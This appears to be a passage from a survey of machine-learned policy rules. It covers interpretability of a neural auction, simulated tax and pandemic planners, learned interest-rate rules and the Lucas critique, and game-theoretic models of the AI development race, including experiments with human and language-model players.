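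The defences made attacks require more computation. At 4,096 positions per move, the new attacker won only 4% of games. The last attacker from the nine rounds was stronger and won 42% even at 65,536 positions. Human players find the various rings similar and about equally easy to defend against, but the program had learned to handle only particular rings. A person who edits a readable rule can try to write the general case directly, as with the extra question in the Pong tree.

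### Testing features inside a neural auction

Researchers can still study what happens inside a network that is too large for an exact proof and has no readable copy. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* for a network that runs auctions with two bidders and five items. The network receives the bidders' values and some public information, and decides who gets each item and what they pay.

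They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the auction network's internal numbers as a combination of a few *features* from a long list. The auction network had 64 such numbers for each bidder and item at the layer they studied. The autoencoder had 512 features, with at most 32 active at once. Replacing the original numbers with the autoencoder's version barely changed the auction's results, so the features captured nearly everything that mattered at that layer.

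A language model was then given auctions in which a feature was active and described what the feature seemed to represent. To test the description, a separate model call used it to predict whether the feature would be active in other auctions. The feature was active in about half of these test auctions. Across all features, 63% of the predicted activations were correct, and the predictions included 67% of the real ones. This is only slightly better than chance, and some descriptions were misleading. For one feature, described as indicating a low profit for the bidder, only 35% of the predicted activations were correct.

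Interventions give stronger evidence than correlations, which can arise even when a feature has no influence on the outcome. The researchers multiplied each feature by 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 and measured the effect on an outcome chosen in advance, such as the seller's revenue or a bidder's profit. For 165 of the 512 features, the outcome moved in the predicted direction at every step, which shows that these features influence the auction's results.

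Kong and colleagues also measured how strengthening each of the 165 features affects the gain from misreporting. It significantly increased the gain for 26 features and reduced it for 17. Doubling one feature that raises bidders' profits increased the average gain by 0.033, on a scale where an item is worth at most 1. They also studied a simpler auction with one item and a known optimal rule. Given one case where the item should be sold and one where it shouldn't, the strength of another feature correctly distinguished them 96% of the time.

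None of this gives bidders a rule they can use, because even someone who knew all 165 features couldn't work out by hand who would win or what they would pay. The audit covers a more complicated auction than the proofs by Guo and colleagues, which apply only to a single item and tiny networks. But those proofs rule out any gain from misreporting. Kong and colleagues searched for profitable misreports numerically, so a bidder might find a better one that the search missed.

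## Rules for taxes, pandemics and interest rates from simulated economies

A tax schedule, like an auction, is a set of rules that people respond to. If a government raises its top rate, high earners may work less or move income into another year, and a good schedule has to allow for this. One way to predict such responses is to train simulated taxpayers and a simulated government together.

### Training taxpayers and a tax planner together

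*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates a small economy of four or ten agents that collect wood and stone, trade them, and earn coins by building houses. Some agents earn more per house than others. Each agent's reward rises with its income after tax and falls with the amount it works. A *planner*, representing the government, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of every simulated year and divides the revenue equally among the agents.

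The planner is looking for the taxes that work best once the agents have adjusted to them, while each agent is looking for the behaviour that pays best under the current taxes. All of them are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. If they all started learning at once, none would have a stable target, so training happens in stages:

1. The agents learn to work and trade without taxes.
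2. They practise under almost random tax rates, so that they can respond to many different schedules.
3. The planner starts to learn, and the agents keep adapting to it.

In a simpler economy, where each person makes only one decision, the planner set nearly the same taxes as the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is optimal there. In the building world with four agents, the planner beat the Saez formula by 8% on a weighted average of the agents' well-being, and by 12% when the goal was equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The planner made these gains even though the agents had learned to reduce their taxes by earning a lot in some years and little in others.

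The learned tax schedules are strange. With four agents, rates are highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and much lower just below and above that range. Zheng and colleagues write that they can't explain the schedules intuitively. The planner also receives data on trade and on what the agents own, so its taxes could depend on these in complicated ways.

In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) replaced everything the planner observes with constants and found that it performed just as well. They concluded that fixed tax rates are enough in this simulated economy. A list of seven tax rates could therefore replace the planner's network. The list is easy to read, but it doesn't show why those rates work.

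### Pandemic rules for 51 governments

In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) applied the two-level method to COVID-19 in the United States. They chose a readable form for the rules and trained them directly in that form, so there was no network to copy.

The 51 agents represent the governments of the 50 U.S. states and Washington, D.C. Each sets the strictness of its pandemic restrictions on a scale from 1 to 10 and can change it at most once every 28 days. The planner represents the federal government, which pays people between $0 and about $55 a day and can change the amount every 90 days.

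The simulator divides each state's population into people who are susceptible, infected, recovered or vaccinated. (The recovered group includes the dead.) Stricter measures reduce transmission about 29 days later and raise unemployment. Each government tries to maximise

welfare = α × H + (1 − α) × E

where H is a health index that falls with deaths, E is an economic index that rises with output, and α is the priority given to health. Staying fully open gives H = 0 and E = 1, and the strictest measures give H = 1 and E = 0. The researchers inferred each α from the measures taken in 2020, on the assumption that each government had chosen well by its own standards. Federal payments count towards a state's output, so they make unemployment less painful and strict measures more attractive. The federal government bears the cost of borrowing.

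The rule for the states is *log-linear*:

P(level j) = exp(bⱼ + Σₖ Wₖⱼ × oₖ) / Z

Here oₖ is an input, such as the number of infected people, and Wₖⱼ is its weight for level j. bⱼ is the state's general leaning towards that level, and Z makes the ten probabilities add up to 1. All states share the weights, but each has its own ten leanings. If the weight on infections is 0.7 higher for level 8 than for level 3, the ratio of level 8's probability to level 3's roughly doubles each time the infection input rises by 1, because exp(0.7) ≈ 2.

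Trott and colleagues compared the learned rules with the real measures in a simulation of March 2020 to April 2021. Federal welfare was 4.7% higher under the learned rules, and 33 of the 51 state-level governments did better. The rules imposed stricter measures at the start and relaxed them sooner, which led to considerably fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. Federal payments came to $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality, which helped the federal score but is one reason the states gained less. When the researchers quadrupled the weight the planner gave to health relative to the economy, payments rose to $4.4 trillion, so the size of the payments depends heavily on a value judgement.

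The comparison also favours the learned rules, because the simulator was fitted to data from 2020 that no government had in March of that year. Trott and colleagues treat this data as a substitute for expert knowledge. They don't compare the log-linear rules with neural networks, so it is unknown how much welfare is lost by using the simpler form.

### What the pandemic weights show

The weights mostly match common sense. Higher numbers of susceptible and infected people push a state towards stricter measures, and higher numbers of recovered and vaccinated people push it towards looser ones. But the time since the start of the simulation also pushes strongly towards looser measures, so a rule like this could relax restrictions during a new wave just because time has passed. Trott and colleagues point out that someone who notices such a weight can retrain the rule to rely less on time, or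 not at all. The problem would have been much harder to spot in a neural network.

A single weight can still mislead when read on its own. In the simulator, deaths are always 2% of the recovered group and the rule uses both numbers, so weight could be shifted from one to the other without changing any decision. The four population groups add up to the whole population, so increasing all four weights for a level has the same effect as increasing the state's leaning towards that level. The published weights are also averages over ten training runs, so they may not match any rule the researchers tested.

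### Testing the pandemic rules in a wrong simulator

To test how the learned rules would do if the simulator was wrong, Trott and colleagues changed two of the simulator's settings without retraining the rules. They made transmission respond up to 15% more or less strongly to restrictions, and unemployment up to 50% more or less strongly. The learned rules still beat the real measures in most combinations, but not in some of the more extreme ones.

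This is partly because the learned rules could react to the changed levels of infection and unemployment, while the simulation replayed the real measures unchanged, even though real governments would have reacted too.

The tests also didn't change the structure of the simulator, in which infections never cross state lines, nobody catches the disease twice, and restrictions work equally well however tired of them people are. Even with the real measures, the simulator explained only 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths in early 2021, the period after the data it was fitted to. Trott and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say they don't endorse using the learned rules for public policy.

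### The Taylor rule and its learned rivals

Economists have much more experience with simple rules for interest rates. A central bank usually raises its rate to bring down inflation and lowers it to support a weak economy. In 1993, the economist John Taylor showed that a short formula described the decisions of the US Federal Reserve quite well:

i = 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y

Here i is the interest rate and π is inflation, both in percent. The *output gap* y is the percentage by which the economy's output is above its sustainable level. If inflation is 3% and output is 1% below that level, the rule gives a rate of 1 + 4.5 − 0.5 = 5%.

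The main argument for such a simple rule is that nobody knows which model of the economy is right. Levin, Wieland and Williams compared rules in four models in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*. The simple rules that worked best set the change in the interest rate rather than its level. A rule of this kind tuned to one model came very close to the best possible results in the other three. Rules with more inputs could be tuned more finely to one model but typically did badly in the others.

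Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, used machine learning to look for better rules. They fitted two models to 80 quarters of US data from 1987 to 2007, one made of linear equations and the other of small neural networks. They then trained rules in each model, some with the same form as Taylor's and others that were small neural networks.

The table shows how the rules did when the researchers replayed those years. The loss is the average of the squared distance of inflation from 2% and the squared output gap. The last column gives the variance of inflation and output in 11 models built by other economists, relative to the Taylor rule. The "balanced approach" is a well-known variant of the Taylor rule that responds twice as strongly to output. π₋₁ and y₋₁ are the previous quarter's values.

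| Rule | Formula | Loss in the linear model | Loss in the network model | Variance in 11 other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | – | 1.91 | 1.91 | – |
| Taylor rule | 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y | 1.96 | 7.36 | 1 |
| Balanced approach | 1 + 1.5π + y | 2.21 | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| Learned in the linear model | 1.14 + 2.54π + 0.42y | 1.80 | – | 0.88 |
| Learned in the network model | 0.86 + 1.35π + 0.78y | – | 1.18 | 1.11 |
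| The same, with the previous quarter | 0.24 + 0.66π + 1.05π₋₁ + 0.15y + 0.79y₋₁ | – | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| Small neural network | – | – | 1.04 | not tested |

The Taylor rule's terrible result in the network model is due more to that model than to the rule. When output is below its sustainable level in this model, raising interest rates *increases* inflation. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that this reflects the 1990s, when inflation fell while the economy recovered, partly because computers became cheaper. A rule trained in this model can depend on a pattern that may not last.

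This may help explain why the best Taylor-type rule in the network model did 11% worse than Taylor's own rule in the 11 other models. The version that also uses the previous quarter did slightly worse in the network model but 19% better than Taylor's rule elsewhere, so more inputs don't always make a rule less robust. That version's advantage came entirely from the eight models built after the 2008 financial crisis, and it only matched Taylor's rule in the three older ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 version of this study as finding lower variances under the learned rules, but in the 2021 figures this is true of some learned rules and not others.

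The neural-network rule had the lowest loss, about 12% below that of the best readable rule. It couldn't be tested in the other models, which were set up for linear rules. Because it has only two inputs, Hinterlang and Tänzer could plot it as a surface, which revealed a flaw. When output is already above its sustainable level, the rule *lowers* the interest rate as output rises further, even if inflation is too high. They suspect that training never reached such situations. They also note that a network is harder for a central bank to explain to the public, which could damage the bank's credibility.

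More complicated learning methods don't necessarily find better rules. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, Feinstein and Chen, 2025) compared nine methods with the Taylor rule, and basic Q-learning with a lookup table did best. But Q-learning's average score of −615 had a spread of about 310 in either direction, so the ranking is uncertain.

### When people respond to the rule itself

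In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that past data can be a poor guide to the effects of a new public policy because people change their behaviour when the rules change. This is known as the *Lucas critique*.

Suppose a consultant earns $100,000 every year and pays 40% tax. The government considers alternating between 20% and 60%. Its records show that incomes hardly change from year to year, so it expects the same average revenue of $40,000. Once the new rule is in force, the consultant bills for two years of work in each low-tax year. The government now collects 20% of $200,000 every two years, or $20,000 a year. Its records were accurate, but they came from years with a constant tax, when people had no reason to shift income from one year to another.

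Hinterlang and Tänzer face this problem because they changed the interest-rate rule while keeping the equations for inflation and output fixed. If firms expect the central bank to fight inflation harder, they may raise prices less, and the old equations would no longer hold. Hinterlang and Tänzer expect the effect to be small because the Federal Reserve was already aiming for low inflation in those years. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes the related defence that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change. This defence is less convincing for the rule learned in the linear model, which responds to inflation with a coefficient of 2.54 instead of 1.5 and would have kept interest rates higher on average than they actually were.

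Testing rules in other models answers more of the critique. In most modern economic models, people know the central bank's rule and plan ahead, so their behaviour changes with it. In at least one of the 11 models, however, behaviour depends only on the past.

### What retraining the agents can and can't fix

Zheng and colleagues write that the Lucas critique doesn't apply to the AI Economist, because its agents adapt to every new tax. The agents do learn to shift income between years, much like the consultant. The experiment also shows how past data can mislead a planner. The Saez formula needs an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes, called the *elasticity*. A standard analysis of the simulated tax records gave an estimate of about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of around 3.

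Much of this gap arises because the agents trade with each other. When the tax on high incomes rises, the best builder buys less wood and stone, so the poorer agents who sell them also earn less. The usual estimate omits this effect, but retrained agents reproduce it.

Retraining changes the agents' behaviour but not their preferences or the actions available to them. The researchers set how much the agents value money and dislike work. The agents can't emigrate, hide income or campaign against a tax, so the planner isn't trained to account for these responses. The agents also get far more practice than any taxpayer could, with training runs of up to a billion samples. Real people may respond more slowly, or in ways that wouldn't appear in the simulation however long the agents trained.

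An experiment with people suggests that these differences matter. In an earlier paper, also called *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) reported that a learned tax improved the balance between equality and productivity by 16% over the Saez formula in simulation. When they tried a learned tax on paid online participants without adjusting it, it balanced the two only about as well as the Saez formula. It did better than the formula on another measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

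In the pandemic study, only the governments adapt. Fixed equations fitted to 2020 data determine how the public responds to restrictions, so the Lucas critique still applies fully to the part of the simulator that determines deaths. As with the pricing algorithms, a rule that is safe against the responses it was trained on can still fail against people who have studied it.

Economists are also trying to simulate people who are not perfectly rational. *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, proposes reinforcement learning as a general way to do this.

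### Language models as planners and citizens

Gasztowtt and colleagues replaced the planner's network with a language model. Its prompt describes the economy and lists the measures tried so far with their results, and the model proposes the next one. The other agents then retrain before the proposal is scored. In three test worlds, this planner needed fewer trials than five other methods to find good measures. But in two of the three, the AI Economist did no better than a simple method that usually repeats the best option so far and occasionally tries another at random.

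In *LLM Economist* (2025), language models act as both the workers and the planner who sets their taxes. The workers, who have different personas, adapt to a tax schedule for a simulated year before the planner revises it. The resulting taxes were about as good for social welfare as those from the Saez formula, which suggests that the method works but not yet that it can improve on the formula. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner increased equality without much loss of productivity. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026) describes a system for training language models to set public policy inside standard macroeconomic models, but the tables for its main results are still blank.

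Using language models as citizens could avoid one problem with retrained agents, which is that researchers have to write down exactly what people want. But the models' preferences may be wrong too. According to *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025), language-model agents give less weight to losses and future rewards than people do. A planner trained with such agents might underestimate how much people would save in response to a tax break on pensions.

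*Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware Llm-Driven Generative System* (2026) scores an economy of 100 language-model agents on whether its ups and downs look realistic and whether booms and recessions come at the right time. A simulation could score well on both and still mispredict how people would respond to a tax that no government has tried.

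## Rules from models of the race to build AI

Models of competition between AI developers are much smaller than simulated economies. Most have two players and a few parameters, so their solutions can often be written as rules of a sentence or two. These rules are easy to read, but checking whether their assumptions hold for real developers is much harder.

### The price of computing power

A government that wants safer AI could try to make computing power ("compute") more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied when this would work. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

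performance: p = B × Xₚ^β

safety: s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of compute spent on performance and safety, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance. Safety s gives the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. The winner receives a prize if there is no disaster. If a disaster occurs, every developer suffers a loss.

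Jensen and colleagues couldn't find a formula for the equilibrium, so they computed it. Their solver starts from arbitrary spending plans, replaces each with the best response to the others, and repeats this until the plans stop changing. They derived a rule from many such solutions. If the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β.

Multiplying both amounts of compute by c multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a price rise makes every developer halve both amounts. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41%. If θ is 0.5, they fall by 16%. The same price rise can therefore raise or lower safety, depending on how safety scales with compute and performance. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on this than on how performance scales.

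In these models, giving one developer very cheap compute brings the risk of disaster close to zero, because its rivals can't keep up and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk. The first result assumes that the prize is fixed, since a developer that profits from performance itself would keep spending on performance. If one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, whether to subsidise that developer depends on whether every developer can cause a disaster or only the winner can.

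Jensen and colleagues tested each of these rules at a finite number of parameter combinations, and none has been proved. They call the rules robust observations rather than strict mathematical results.

### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, proved their rules. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), which they can change at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for something like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm i earns

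profit = exp(m × own capability − h × rival's capability)

where m is greater than h and both are positive. Firms value future profits less than current ones.

A firm that follows the *racing* strategy always develops at full speed. Under the *pacing* strategy, its speed depends on its position:

- Tied firms race while they are below the threshold and move at speed g once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting for safety research to catch up would cost too much.
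- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead plays its best response to a follower that races. It may pause at once, race for a while first, or race forever.

The table gives the result for the simplest case, in which the disaster rate λ is the same everywhere above the threshold. If the rate rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an equivalent constant rate.

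| Disaster rate | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(m − h) | yes | no |
| λ between the two limits | yes | yes |
| λ above (1 − g)m | no | yes |

Both limits compare extra profit growth with extra risk. The lower limit concerns two tied firms. If they race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(m − h), but they face the disaster rate λ. The upper limit concerns a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g, it gives up (1 − g)m in growth and avoids the risk for as long as it stays ahead.

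In one illustration, g is 0.5, m is 2, h is 1 and the discount rate is 3, so the limits on λ are 0.5 and 1. If λ is 0.9, firms that start tied at the threshold each earn 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race (relative to their initial profit), yet both outcomes are equilibria. If time is measured in years, a λ of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster in the first year above the threshold. Even at the lower limit, the chance is 39%. The values are only illustrative, but firms in this model can find it profitable to race at enormous risk when capability raises profits quickly.

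Faster safety research and a higher disaster rate both favour pacing. Patience also favours pacing if the risk grows with the distance above the threshold. When λ is at or below the upper limit, a simpler rule can also sustain pacing: each firm paces as long as both always have, and races forever once either has stopped pacing. This rule works exactly when the payoff from pacing is at least as high as the payoff from racing.

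Fudenberg and Koh then add secrecy. A firm's new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay L, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. Between the two limits, pacing can now last only if the delay is short enough. Below the lower limit it can't last however short the delay is, and above the upper limit it can last with any delay. With the values above, their equation gives a maximum delay of about seven months if λ is 0.9, but only about one month if λ is 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by admitting outside evaluators who track internal progress.

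### What a copy of the pacing strategy could miss

Nobody appears to have extracted a decision tree from this model. If someone did, the tree could go wrong even with near-perfect fidelity.

Suppose a researcher draws 100,000 situations at random, looks up the pacing strategy's speed in each, and trains a tree on them. Capability can take any value, so practically none of the situations contains an exact tie. The tree learns one rule for firms that are behind and another for firms that are ahead. It places the boundary halfway between the nearest examples on either side. If those examples are a deficit of 0.0004 and a lead of 0.0006, the boundary is a lead of 0.0001. Tied firms then count as behind, so both race, which keeps them tied, and they keep racing until there is a disaster. If the examples are instead a deficit of 0.0006 and a lead of 0.0004, the resulting tree agrees with the first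 in all 100,000 situations, but it counts tied firms as ahead, so they stay close to the threshold.

Training the tree on records of actual play would cause a different problem, which also arose with the pricing algorithms. If the firms start tied at the threshold, both move at speed g forever, so a tree trained on these records has the single leaf "develop at speed g". In the example with λ = 0.9, a firm that races against this rule earns about 0.417, more than the 0.40 from pacing. Against the full pacing strategy, in which the other firm races to catch up, the same deviation earns only 0.345. To avoid both problems, the researcher would have to add exact ties and forced deviations to the training data.

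### Thresholds in an idealised race

Some models reduce each firm's choice to safe or unsafe development. In Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, unsafe firms are s times as fast but lose everything with probability p. If the final prize matters far more than income along the way, two unsafe firms earn (1 − p)s times as much per round as two safe ones. Safety is therefore better for the group if

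p > 1 − 1/s

But an unsafe firm takes the whole prize from a safe one. In a simulated population where firms imitate successful competitors, safety spreads only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only between them, since firms choose safety anyway above 78% and unsafe development is better for the group below 33%. "The group" includes only the developers, so this calculation leaves out harm to anyone else. The advice also depends on the length of the race. If the prize is so distant that income along the way matters more, firms may take less risk than would benefit them, and the model's results support encouraging risk.

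*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turns a version of this race into a game for two people. In each round, a safe choice moves a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice moves them 1.5. Players also earn a small amount each round, with more for an unsafe choice. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100, and tied players get 50 each. A winner or tied player then loses everything with a probability equal to the maximum risk p times the share of rounds in which they chose unsafe development.

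If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, their expected payoffs are:

| | Opponent always safe | Opponent always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p) | (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − p) |

Both players choosing safety is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − p), which holds when p is at least 0.515. Both players racing unsafely is an equilibrium if 68(1 − p) is at least 5.4, which holds when p is at most 0.921. Only racing is an equilibrium below 0.515, both are between the two values, and only safety is above 0.921. Two safe players already earn more than two unsafe ones once p exceeds 0.132.

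A small error in the estimated risk can reverse the advice. Suppose the true risk p is 0.53, but an adviser estimates 0.50. At 0.50, a player gains 1.8 by switching to unsafe development against a safe opponent, so the adviser concludes that an agreement to be safe can't hold without enforcement. At 0.53, the player loses 1.8 by switching, so the agreement would hold without enforcement. A player who acts on the wrong estimate alone loses very little, but if both players do, each has an expected payoff of 32 instead of 59.

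The thresholds also depend on which strategies the model allows. Fernández Domingos and Han added two that copy the opponent's previous choice, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Always playing safe was then no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they tested. In a nine-round race with p = 0.9, a player who makes one unsafe choice against an always-safe opponent wins by half a step with only a 10% risk of losing everything. The player's expected payoff is about 99 instead of 59. At p = 0.6, mutual safety was an equilibrium with two strategies, but with four, the only equilibrium is unsafe play. At p = 0.9, the only equilibrium with four strategies is to start safe and then copy the opponent.

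### What people and language models did

In the experiment, pairs of people played at a maximum risk of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues later had language models play the same game against copies of themselves (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). The table shows how often each chose unsafe development. The first row comes from a simulated population with the four strategies, in which successful strategies spread quickly.

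| Player | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.6 | Risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

People didn't behave as if they had a threshold. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 0.9 than at 0.6, but found no difference. The simulated population resembled people only after the researchers reduced the influence of successful strategies and added more random changes.

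In one analysis, the odds that a player made an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. This fits a rule of copying the opponent, but the researchers looked for the pattern only after their main predictions had failed. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, a link between falling behind and unsafe play, which was statistically significant in only some of the analyses.

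The language models had no common strategy. Across seven models, the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 came closest to following a threshold, almost always choosing the unsafe option at low risk and almost never at high risk. But the wording of the prompt could affect choices more than the game did. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate test, a small open model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Most of the models in the race were also small, so stronger ones might play differently.

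### Where the rules come from

No published study appears to have extracted a tree, formula or program from the solution of an AI-race model. Pham and colleagues did train decision trees, but on recorded play rather than on an equilibrium. One tree used five rounds of play to classify a player as a person or as one of the seven models, and was right 39% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. They also used random forests, which combine many trees, to predict players' next choices. For people, the opponent's previous choice was the most useful input, but the predictions were barely better than guessing.

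The short rules above come from proofs, hand calculation or inspection of computed results. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also relies on analysis. It models an AI provider and the firms that use its technology, working backwards from their last decision to their first.

The compute-pricing model would be the most natural one to extract a rule from, because its solver can produce as many examples as a researcher wants. The researcher could record whether a price rise improves safety for thousands of combinations of α, β and θ, and then search for a rule that predicts when it does. A decision tree could only approximate the boundary in steps, but symbolic regression could find the expression θβ − α directly, and the researcher could compare it with the rule that Jensen and colleagues found by inspection.

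### Using the models as guidance

One reason to model the AI race is to test claims that people otherwise make without stating their assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines the common view that a country can never benefit from pausing the development of superintelligence, because its rival would carry on. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or pause. Whether pausing benefits them depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and the harm from losing control of it. If that harm is great enough, both states prefer to pause whatever the other does. If it is somewhat smaller, each may want to pause only if the other does too, so the obstacle is a lack of trust rather than a conflict of interests. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that restraint can be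 profitable without government intervention.

The models also show which facts would settle a disagreement. The case for taxing compute depends on how safety scales, and the case for firms pacing themselves depends on how long they can hide their progress.

But for now, many of these quantities are guesses. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys in which experts disagreed widely. A simplified version of their model shows how much the assumed risk matters. In this version, a state is sure to win if it races and gets nothing if it pauses. If a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C, racing is better than pausing when 0.85 − 0.15C is positive, which means C is below about 5.7. If the risk is 5% instead, racing is better whenever C is below 19.

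A model's fixed assumptions can also hide options. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can't speed up safety research, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also takes the rate of safety progress as given and the same for every player. A government that subsidised safety research would change the rate these models hold constant. This problem is a version of the Lucas critique.

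Some models of the race offer no stable plan to recommend. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models two developers who invest to come first in a ranking. If the ranking reacts sharply enough to small differences in quality, no pair of fixed investments is an equilibrium. When the developers are tied, each gains by investing slightly more, and when only one invests, the other gains by investing enough to overtake it. Other models have several equilibria, and a rule such as "keep pace" is good advice only if the rival is expected to follow it too.

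Different models can even predict opposite effects from the same action. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms should reveal their internal progress. But Roussel and colleagues cite a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely. In that model, developers make a single decision about safety, so a firm that learns how close its rival is can cut corners in response but can't later punish the rival for doing the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other continuously, and the threat of a race deters them from speeding up. Whether openness helps therefore depends partly on whether real developers would notice a rival's acceleration in time to respond.
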